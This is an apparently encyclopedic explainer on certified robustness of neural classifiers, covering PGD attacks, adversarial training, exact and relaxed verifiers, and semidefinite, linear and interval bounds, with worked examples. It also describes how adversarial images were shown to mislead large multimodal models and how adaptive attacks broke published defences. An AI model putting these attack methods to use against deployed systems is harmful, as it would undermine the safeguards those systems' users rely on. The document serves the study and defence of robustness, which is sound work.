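# Certified robustness of neural classifiers: certificate regularisation and randomised smoothing

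## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input, within a stated size, will alter a given classifier's decision. Researchers sought such proofs because neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units with learned weights, are easy to fool. Someone who knows a network's weights can imperceptibly change the pixels of a photograph and make the network classify it as a different object. An input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

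The problem is more than a decade old and persists. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) perturbed images using a standard attack on publicly available models. The same images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, whose weights the researchers had never seen. Systems with certificates are much smaller. Most are image classifiers, and most results come from three labelled image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. ImageNet contains photographs of a thousand kinds of object, usually scaled to 224×224 pixels.

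### Scores, margins and norm balls

A classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. The answer is right as long as every margin is positive, so an attacker succeeds by pushing any one of them below zero.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do, which researchers call the threat model. Usually the attacker may choose any input within a distance ε of the original, a set called a norm ball. The ℓ∞ ball measures distance by the largest change to any single coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 ball measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.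 *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by 8. Researchers normally also assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and any defence. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that the proof also holds against attackers who know less.

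The norm ball is an imperfect proxy for the set of images that look the same to a person. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study in which they showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. They estimated that about one image in ten no longer fitted its original label, so a classifier with human judgement would score around 90% at that radius.

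### What an attack can establish

The obvious way to find out whether a classifier is robust is to attack it. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball and computes how the loss (the training penalty, which is high when the classifier is wrong) changes with each input coordinate. It then takes a small step that raises the loss and, if the step has left the ball, moves back to the nearest point inside. For the ℓ∞ ball one step is

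x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

where y is the correct label, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α the step size and Π the return to the ball. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around PGD. They posed robust training as a nested problem: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss an attacker can cause,

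min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. Each round of training attacks the current images with PGD, then updates the weights on the attacked versions. This method remains the standard among defences supported only by experiments.

Their measurements also show what an attack cannot establish. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly. Against 40 steps of PGD it scored 93.2%, and against 100 steps with twenty random restarts 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8 brightness steps, the figures were 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Within each dataset the network was the same throughout and only the effort of the search changed. Each figure counts the inputs on which one particular search came back empty-handed, so true robust accuracy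 (the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly everywhere in the ball) can be lower but never higher. A certificate errs in the opposite direction. Every correctly classified input that it covers really is robust, and some inputs that it fails to cover may be robust too. Hence, at any given radius,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

*Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a risk of training against an attack. The attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and an optimiser can reduce that bound by finding weights that make it loose. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

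Something close to this happened repeatedly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. PGD had no useful gradient to follow on these classifiers, so their measured robustness looked high. The researchers replaced the parts that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over any randomness. This broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. Adversarial training with PGD withstood attack, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

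Researchers responded by testing new defences against attacks designed for them, but these tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen more published defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and used known tools to substantially reduce the accuracy of every one. A finite list of failed attacks cannot prove a defence robust because, as Athalye and colleagues had already noted, an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to show that there is none.

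Evaluation is now more uniform. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also takes account of attacks tailored to a model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with a ten-step attack also takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. The 75.28% score is only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

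### A case where the radius is exact

For a linear classifier nobody has to search, because a short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose an input has three coordinates and there are two classes. Subtracting the rival's weights from the correct class's weights leaves w = (2, −1, 0.5), and the margin at the original input is 0.7. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ, the margin becomes

0.7 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃.

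Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change each coordinate independently by up to ε. The most damaging attack lowers the first and third coordinates and raises the second, each by the full ε, which reduces the margin by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε. The 3.5 is the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The decision is therefore safe for every ε below 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the three changes reduce the margin by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, bringing it to zero. Raghunathan and colleagues give the general form of this bound and the attack that attains it, so the bound is tight.

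Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker does best to move the input in the direction opposite to w. The scores tie at a distance equal to the margin divided by the Euclidean length of w. That length is √(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 2.29, so the radius is 0.7/2.29, or about 0.31.

The second number is larger but is not a stronger guarantee, because neither ball contains the other. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.31 includes points where a single coordinate has moved by 0.3, which lie outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball are about 0.35 from the centre, so they lie outside the ℓ2 ball. A certified radius therefore means little without its norm. With more than two classes, one repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest radius.

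### Exact and conservative verifiers

This calculation is not reliable for deep networks. Many of them use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two states, the network is linear and the reasoning above applies. But many ReLUs may switch inside a ball of useful size, and each combination of states has its own weight vector. The gradient at the original input therefore describes only the linear region that contains that input. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that defences that shrank this gradient tended to produce sharp curvature close to the training points, which made the linear estimate useless there.

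One needs the worst case over all the pieces, and a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their own networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. They still proved several properties of these networks, including robustness around certain inputs, because their algorithm splits the problem on a ReLU only when it has to and can ignore many ReLUs.

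Reluplex is an exact (or "complete") verifier. Given enough time, it either proves that no adversarial example exists in the ball or reports that one does. A conservative ("sound but incomplete") verifier solves a relaxation, an easier problem that gives an estimate of the margin no higher than the true value. If the estimate stays positive, the verifier issues a certificate. If not, it issues none, and the result doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists or the estimate was too low. Conservative verifiers are much faster than exact ones, but they can fail to certify radii at which the classifier is safe. In the linear example, a verifier that put the loss of margin at 5ε instead of 3.5ε would certify every radius below 0.14 but none from there up to 0.2, although the classifier is safe in that range too.

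The best current tools mix the two. They compute a conservative bound and, where it fails, divide the problem into cases (for instance by fixing the state of a ReLU) and bound each case again. They go on until they have a proof, a counterexample or no time left. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how far this gets. The competition's problems include an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, although some of its instances let the attacker touch only one pixel. More telling are the figures for CIFAR-10 networks that their makers had trained with verification in mind. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each test image at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255:

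| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

If the only undecided images are those whose verification did not finish, the first network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wider network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy but might still be more robust. These ranges illustrate why Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major computational bottleneck.

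### Training, certifying and counting

The word "certified" is used for three different activities that are easy to confuse. One is certified training, which takes place before anything is proved. It adjusts the network's weights so that a verifier can later prove robustness on many inputs, but it doesn't guarantee anything about any particular input.

A verifier certifies a trained network for one input and one radius at a time. It proves that the network's decision is constant throughout the ball of that radius around the input. The proof does not require the correct label, so a misclassified input can also be certified.

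Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a given radius. A misclassified input does not count, even if its prediction is certified. Because certified accuracy describes only the test set, a score of 66% does not prove that the network is robust on a new image, which needs its own certificate.

Because verification is hard, researchers have tried to change what they verify. Raghunathan and colleagues, who derive their certificate from a semidefinite program (a kind of convex optimisation problem), argue for training the network so that its robustness can be proved. Cohen and colleagues take any classifier that copes well with random noise, run it on many noisy copies of the input, and certify the class it predicts most often. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are sceptical of both approaches. They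 argue that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class, which is not enough to make a system secure.

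## Training a network against a semidefinite certificate

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so adversarial training can favour weights that merely make the attack less effective. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed minimising an upper bound instead. Suppose that two settings of a network's weights, A and B, have the same true worst-case loss of 1.0. An attack reaches a loss of 0.9 on A but only 0.2 on B, where the gradients are misleading. Training against the attack favours B, although B is no safer. An upper bound is also inexact, but its errors have the opposite effect. If the bound is 1.1 on A and 3.0 on B, training against it favours A, where it is close to the true loss.

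Training against the bound also steers the network away from weights that are robust for reasons the bound fails to capture. The bound must be differentiable and quick to compute, since training uses it at every step. Exact verifiers at the time could take hours on a single input, even for a network with a few hundred hidden units. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore restricted themselves to ℓ∞ attacks on networks with one hidden layer, which have enough structure for a fast bound.

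### Bounding the gradient over the whole ball

A network of this kind multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, applies a function σ (here the ReLU) to each of the m results, and adds these up with a second set of weights to get the class scores. For one rival class, let v be the rival's second-layer weights minus the correct class's. Then

f(x) = v · σ(Wx)

is the rival's score minus the correct class's score, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The attacker wins by making f positive.

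A network with two inputs and two hidden ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (0.5, −0.5), the first ReLU receives 0 and the second receives 1. So f = −1, and the correct class leads by 1.

The derivation starts from an exact identity. Along a straight line from x to a perturbed input x̃, f changes by the gradient accumulated on the way:

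f(x̃) = f(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + τ(x̃ − x)) · (x̃ − x) dτ.

No coordinate of x̃ − x is larger than ε, so the product inside the integral is at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, just as for a linear classifier. The whole line lies inside the ball, so

f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε · max over x′ in the ball of ‖∇f(x′)‖₁.

The gradient therefore has to be small everywhere in the ball, and not only at its centre.

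For a general network this maximum is intractable. With one hidden layer, the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = Wᵀ diag(v) σ′(Wx),

where diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal. The input appears only in σ′(Wx), the list of the hidden units' slopes. A ReLU has slope 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on. Raghunathan and colleagues discard the input and let the slopes be any numbers s between 0 and 1. This can only raise the maximum, so the bound stays sound. It may become looser, because some combinations of slopes may not occur anywhere in the ball, or for any input at all.

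In the example, the first unit contributes s₁ · (1, 1) to the gradient and the second contributes s₂ · (−1, 1), so the gradient is (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂). Its ℓ1 norm, |s₁ − s₂| + s₁ + s₂, is twice the larger of the two slopes, so it is at most 2. Hence f can rise by at most 2ε, and a lead of 1 is safe for every ε below 0.5. For this input, this bound is exact, because raising x₂ by ε and leaving x₁ unchanged brings f to −1 + 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.5.

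For larger networks it helps to remove the absolute values. The ℓ1 norm of a vector z is the largest value of t · z over all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1, because the best t simply copies the signs of z. The quantity to compute becomes

max over s ∈ [0,1]ᵐ and t ∈ [−1,1]ᵈ of tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s,

where d is the number of input coordinates. This is a quadratic programme, meaning that the objective multiplies variables in pairs. The maximum occurs at a corner, where every slope is 0 or 1, but 500 hidden units have 2⁵⁰⁰ such patterns. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, proved that the problem is MAXSNP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no fast algorithm can approximate the answer as closely as one likes.

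### Relaxing the problem as in MAXCUT

Raghunathan and colleagues noticed a resemblance to MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. This is equivalent to labelling each node +1 or −1 so as to maximise a quadratic expression in the labels. In 1995 Goemans and Williamson replaced each label with a unit vector in many dimensions, and each product of two labels with the inner product of their vectors. The result is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve efficiently. Its optimum is never below the MAXCUT optimum, because the original labels are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line.

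To apply this idea, Raghunathan and colleagues first rewrite each slope as (1 + s)/2, with the new s between −1 and 1. They then stack everything into one vector y = (1, t, s), which has D = d + m + 1 entries. A symmetric matrix M collects the coefficients, so that the objective is ¼ yᵀMy. For the example, M is:

| | 1 | t₁ | t₂ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **t₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
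| **t₂** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **s₁** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **s₂** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(Readers who check the original paper will find that its formula for M pairs the constant 1 with s instead of t. That looks like a misprint, since it does not follow from the preceding equation. Wang and colleagues give the matrix with the pairing used here.)

Now yᵀMy is the same as ⟨M, P⟩, the sum of the entrywise products of M and the matrix P = yyᵀ. Every such P has diagonal entries of at most 1, has no negative eigenvalues (it is "positive semidefinite", written P ⪰ 0) and has rank one. The rank condition is what makes the problem hard. Without it, one gets the certificate:

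f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max over P ⪰ 0 with diag(P) ≤ 1 of ⟨M, P⟩.

With ten classes, the same calculation gives one bound for each pair of classes. The network is certified at x if the right-hand side is negative for every rival class.

In the example, the variables become vectors of length at most 1, with a vector e in place of the constant. The objective is

½ ( 2 t₂·e + t₁·(s₁ − s₂) + t₂·(s₁ + s₂) ).

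For given s₁ and s₂, the value is largest when t₁ points along s₁ − s₂ and both t₂ and e point along s₁ + s₂. It is then ½(2 + ‖s₁ − s₂‖ + ‖s₁ + s₂‖), where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If s₁ and s₂ are ordinary signs, one of these lengths is 2 and the other is 0, so the value is 2, as before. If they are perpendicular vectors, both lengths are √2 and the value is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is the maximum, because the squares of the two lengths add up to at most 4. No setting of the actual ReLUs corresponds to this solution, so the extra 0.41 comes entirely from the relaxation.

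Raghunathan and colleagues compare their bound with two simpler ones. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has Euclidean length at most ε√d. The matrix W multiplies this length by at most W's spectral norm (its largest singular value), the ReLUs cannot increase it, and the output weights v multiply it by at most ‖v‖₂. This gives a rate of √d · ‖W‖₂ · ‖v‖₂. The second bound replaces the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The Frobenius norm is easier to penalise but never smaller than the spectral norm, so using it can only loosen the bound or leave it unchanged. In the example, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and v = (1, −1). The spectral norm of W is √2, its Frobenius norm is 2, and v has length √2.

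| Bound | Calculation | Largest change in f per unit of ε | Certified radius when the lead is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic programme | 2 · max(slopes) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Semidefinite | ½(2 + √2 + √2) | 2.41 | 0.41 |
| Spectral norm | √2 · √2 · √2 | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| Frobenius norm | √2 · 2 · √2 | 4 | 0.25 |

Raghunathan and colleagues treated the relaxation as a heuristic, with no guarantee on how loose it could be. Wang and colleagues later proved that the semidefinite rate never exceeds the quadratic programme's by more than a factor called Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but lies below 1.783. In the example the factor is about 1.21. It was smaller still on a network with 8 hidden units that Wang and colleagues trained on MNIST, where the exact optimum was 134.76 and the semidefinite value was 142.19, while multiplying matrix norms gave 411.90. With 256 units the semidefinite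 value was 425.04 and sampling showed that the optimum was at least 306.98, so the factor was at most 1.39. If the certificate is very loose on some network, the relaxation is probably not the main reason, and a likelier one is the earlier step that let the slopes vary independently of the input.

### Turning the certificate into a penalty

A straightforward training objective adds the maximum of ⟨M, P⟩ to the ordinary classification loss. Computing that maximum directly would require solving a semidefinite program at every weight update, which is slow. Duality, a standard technique, avoids this by turning the maximisation into a matching minimisation.

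Take any permitted P and any vector c of D numbers. Subtracting c from the diagonal of M and adding it back changes nothing:

⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ cᵢPᵢᵢ.

The diagonal entries of P lie between 0 and 1, so the last sum is at most Σ max(cᵢ, 0). They also add up to at most D, which limits the other term to D times the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c), or to zero if no eigenvalue is positive. Writing top(·) for that eigenvalue or zero, one gets

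⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · top(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0).

This holds for every c. Raghunathan and colleagues show that with the best c, the right-hand side equals the maximum on the left, so switching to the dual does not loosen the bound.

The example has D = 5. With c = 0, the largest eigenvalue of M is √6, so the bound on the rate is ¼ · 5 · √6, or about 3.06, which is valid but worse than the spectral bound. With c = (2, 1.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5), M − diag(c) has no positive eigenvalue, so the bound is a quarter of the sum of the entries of c, or 10/4 = 2.5. The best choice is c = (2, √2, 2 + √2, √2, √2), whose entries sum to 4 + 4√2, and the bound is again 1 + √2.

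An optimiser can therefore adjust c alongside the weights, without ever solving the inner problem. The full training objective is

minimise over W, V and c: Σₙ loss(xₙ, yₙ) + Σ over class pairs (i, j) of λᵢⱼ · [ D · top(Mᵢⱼ − diag(cᵢⱼ)) + Σ max(cᵢⱼ, 0) ],

where V holds the second-layer weights of all the classes and λᵢⱼ sets the strength of the penalty for each pair. The classification loss widens the margins on the training images, and the penalty limits how fast an attacker can reduce them.

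The certificate is valid even if training stops early, because the inequality above holds for any c, not only the optimal one. To compute the bound, one multiplies the current value of the bracket by ε/4 and adds f(x). A poor c only makes the certified radius smaller. In the experiments, the values from training were very close to those from solving the semidefinite programs fully. Raghunathan and colleagues used the training values to monitor robustness during training and to tune hyperparameters.

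Most of the computation in each update goes into finding the top eigenvector of M − diag(c), which gives the derivative of the eigenvalue term. For a network with 500 hidden units trained on MNIST's 784-pixel images, the matrix has 1,285 rows, and the ten classes make 45 pairs. Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the work by picking one class at random for each update and using only the nine pairs that contain it. They found the eigenvectors with the iterative Lanczos algorithm and used a full eigendecomposition when it failed to converge.

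They also found that penalising all pairs of digits equally was inefficient, since some pairs limited the certificate much more often than others. They weighted each pair by how often it limited the certificate on the training images, and updated the weights every 20 passes through the data. The resulting network had a better certificate and a lower error under attack.

### The MNIST experiment

Raghunathan and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST, each with one hidden layer of 500 units. They trained one in the ordinary way, one with a penalty on the Frobenius norms of the weights, one with a penalty on their spectral norms, one adversarially with PGD, and one, called SDP-NN, with the semidefinite penalty. They tuned all five to do well against PGD at ε = 0.1, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range.

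SDP-NN misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images and about 15–16% under PGD (the paper gives both figures). The certificate proved that no attack within the ball could raise its error above 35%. Its clean accuracy was therefore 95.8% and its certified accuracy 65%. The two networks with norm penalties both had error rates above that 35% bound under PGD alone.

The adversarially trained network had an error of 11% against PGD, lower than SDP-NN's, but its certificate was far too loose to be useful. The semidefinite bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks, but only SDP-NN was provably robust. Raghunathan and colleagues compare this with software verification, where most properties of arbitrary programs are undecidable, but a programmer can write a program in a way that makes a proof about it possible. They hoped that training could similarly produce networks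 whose robustness can be proved.

The 35% figure counts every uncertified image, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran an exact verifier on the same network, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. They proved that the worst-case error was between 14.36% and 30.81%. The gap is due to images on which the verifier ran out of time. Their attacker must also keep pixel values within the valid range, which may be why the lower figure is below the error that PGD had already found. The original semidefinite certificate had succeeded on 372 of the images that timed out, and counting those as well lowers the upper limit to about 27%.

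Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who had trained SDP-NN, later applied a different semidefinite relaxation to it in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). On 1,000 test images, they certified an error of at most 20%, so the true figure is probably between 15% and 20%. Nearly half of the 35% error certified by the bound used in training therefore came from images on which the network was robust but that bound was too weak to prove it.

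### Two certificates and two networks

At about the same time, Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, developed a bound based on linear programming and trained networks against that. They gave Raghunathan and colleagues a network of the same size as SDP-NN, which the latter called LP-NN. Each network could then be checked with both certificates at ε = 0.1:

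| Network | Error under PGD | Error limit from the semidefinite bound | Error limit from the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-NN | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP-NN | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each certificate gives a useful bound only for the network trained against it. The linear bound proves almost nothing about SDP-NN, although SDP-NN withstands PGD better than LP-NN does. An error bound of 93% or 99% is therefore weak evidence that a network is not robust, because the network may only have been trained against a different certificate.

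Raghunathan and colleagues explain the mismatch in their second paper. The linear bound treats a ReLU exactly if it cannot switch on or off inside the ball, and loses accuracy on each one that can. On a typical image, 20% of LP-NN's hidden units can switch, against 75% of SDP-NN's. The semidefinite penalty treats every unit as free to switch, so it does nothing to prevent switching. It penalises large gradients under any pattern of switches. LP-NN was trained without this penalty, so its gradient may be small around images of digits and large elsewhere, and the semidefinite bound takes the largest value over all possible inputs.

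Neither bound is always tighter than the other, and both groups called the two complementary and suggested combining them. Wong and Kolter also reported that on small networks their method gave a lower certified error but a higher error on unaltered images.

### One hidden layer and one rate for every input

The largest practical limit is network depth. The derivation requires the gradient to depend on a single set of slopes, so that the objective multiplies variables only in pairs. With a second hidden layer, every term contains a sign from t, a slope from the first layer and a slope from the second. This makes the objective cubic, so the MAXCUT relaxation no longer applies directly. Wang and colleagues point out that it is an open question whether any efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the optimum for general problems of this cubic form. They extended semidefinite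 bounds to deeper networks using a different method that tracks a perturbation from layer to layer.

Depth made a large difference to the results. Linear relaxations extend to deeper and convolutional networks, whose units each take input from a small patch of the image, and with such a network Wong and Kolter proved an error of at most 5.8% on MNIST at the same ε. Tjeng and colleagues showed that a larger convolutional network, also trained on a linear bound, had a worst-case error of at most 2.74%. Even these figures date from the early years of certified training, and SDP-NN's 35% is now only of historical interest. Raghunathan and colleagues suspected at the time that their network's shallowness limited its performance, because adversarial training on the same architecture reached 11% error at ε = 0.1, whereas the much larger convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues had about the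 same error at ε = 0.3.

The other limit is that the penalty depends only on the weights and not on the input, so each pair of classes has a single rate for all images and all values of ε. Wang and colleagues describe this rate as a bound on a global Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function can change anywhere. Using one rate for all images means that certification takes very little computation. For a network trained in some other way, the 45 semidefinite programs took about eight hours in total, but they only had to be solved once. After that, the certified radius of any new image is the smallest value of its margin over a rival class divided by the rate for that pair, which takes a single run of the network to compute.

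But this rate is too high wherever the network is flatter than at its worst point. In the small example, both ReLUs receive −1 at the input (−1, 0) and stay off throughout any ball of radius below 0.5 around it, so f does not change there. The certificate still allows for a change of 2.41ε. It also cannot account for bias terms, the constants that most networks add before each ReLU and that help determine which units are on for a given input.

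Later semidefinite verifiers use the input and solve a separate problem for each image. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) showed that the relaxation from the second paper is generally exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and usually loose for several. Work on faster versions continues, for instance in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026). But these verifiers are tools for checking finished networks. Solving the second paper's relaxation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, far too long for a step that training has to repeat many thousands of times.

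## Interval and linear bounds as regularisers, and SingleProp

Researchers turned from the semidefinite penalty to bounds computed layer by layer so that they could train networks with more than one hidden layer. These methods start from the ball around one training image and compute a range for each unit that contains every value the unit can take. The last layer's ranges give a lower limit on each margin, and the training loss rises as these limits fall. Unlike the semidefinite rate, the ranges depend on the image and account for bias terms.

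The methods differ mainly in how much information about each layer they carry to the next. Wong and Kolter's method tracks how each unit depends on the input. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. The method of Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp*, keeps one number besides each unit's ordinary value, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting range contains every value the unit can take.

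### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

Suppose that the number h entering a ReLU lies between known limits l and u. If both limits are positive, the ReLU is always on and returns h. If both are negative, it is always off and returns 0. Researchers call such a unit stable, and a linear formula describes it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, because its graph bends inside the range. Wong and Kolter replace the bent graph with the smallest convex region that contains it, which is a triangle. The output z may then take any value that satisfies

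z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

If l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, the third condition is z ≤ 0.75(h + 0.1). When h is 0.1, the ReLU returns 0.1, but the triangle allows any z from 0.1 to 0.15. The triangle contains every pair (h, z) that the ReLU can produce, so the bound is sound.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. This program has a variable for every unit in the network, and training would have to solve one for each image and each rival class at every step. Like Raghunathan and colleagues with their semidefinite program, Wong and Kolter avoid this by using the dual problem. They showed that a single backward pass through the network, almost identical to the one that computes gradients, produces a feasible dual solution, which is enough for a valid bound.

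The pass starts at the output, where the margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU in that layer with a line, whose slope is 1 if the unit is always on, 0 if it is always off and u/(u − l) if it is unstable. For an unstable unit, the height of the line depends on the sign of the unit's weight in the margin. If the weight is negative, a large output reduces the margin, so the line is the top side of the triangle. If the weight is positive, a small output reduces the margin, so the line has the same slope but runs through the origin, which keeps it below the ReLU. The result is a linear function of the layer below, and the pass repeats the substitution until it reaches the input. It ends with a vector a and a number b such that the margin is at least a · x̃ + b for every x̃ in the ball. The worst case is then the same as for a linear classifier:

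margin ≥ a · x + b − ε‖a‖₁.

The small network from the semidefinite derivation, f(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂), shows the method at work. There f is the rival's lead, so the aim is an upper limit. At the input (0.5, −0.5) with ε = 0.1, the first ReLU receives a number between −0.2 and 0.2 and is unstable. The second receives a number between 0.8 and 1.2 and is always on. The top side of the first unit's triangle is 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1, which gives

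f ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1 − (x₁ − x₂) = −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.1.

The right-hand side is −0.9 at the input, and a perturbation can add at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2, so f is at most −0.7 anywhere in the ball. The true maximum is −0.8, and the semidefinite certificate gives a bound of −0.76.

The pass needs l and u for every hidden unit before it can construct the linear bounds. Wong and Kolter compute them by the same method, treating each hidden unit as the output and working up from the first layer. They call this the least scalable part of the method because it takes a separate pass for every input coordinate and every unstable unit. Training a small convolutional network on MNIST took about five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

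They turned the bound into a training loss by putting the lower bounds on the margins into the usual classification loss. That loss depends only on the differences between scores and grows as the correct class's margins shrink, so the result is never below the true worst-case loss. Their convolutional network had an error of 1.8% on clean MNIST images and 4.1% under PGD at ε = 0.1, where its certified error was 5.8%. Only 1.7% of the test images were therefore neither misclassified under PGD nor certified. The same architecture with ordinary training had an error of 1.1% on clean images and 82% under PGD, and the bound certified none of the images.

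### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks with a much cruder bound. IBP describes the range of each unit by its centre μ and its radius r. At the input, the centre is the image and every radius is ε. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

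where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The next step applies the ReLU to the two ends of each range, μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. This is enough because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises. The formulas take one matrix multiplication each, so bounding the whole network costs about as much as two ordinary passes.

At the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.1, both hidden units of the small network have centre 1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so they range from 0.8 to 1.2 and both ReLUs stay on. The output subtracts the second unit from the first, so IBP gives it centre 0 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which puts f in [−0.4, 0.4]. But with both ReLUs on, f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which stays in [−0.2, 0.2]. The IBP bound is looser because IBP doesn't account for the units sharing the same inputs. For f to reach 0.4, the first unit would have to be at 1.2 while the second was at 0.8,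 which is impossible because the first needs x₁ = 1.1 and the second needs x₁ = 0.9.

Propagating the linear bound's coefficients back to the input cancels x₁ and gives the exact range. This tighter range can determine whether an input is certified. If a bias increased the correct class's lead by 0.3, the upper bound on f would be −0.1 with the linear method and 0.1 with IBP, so only the linear method would certify the input.

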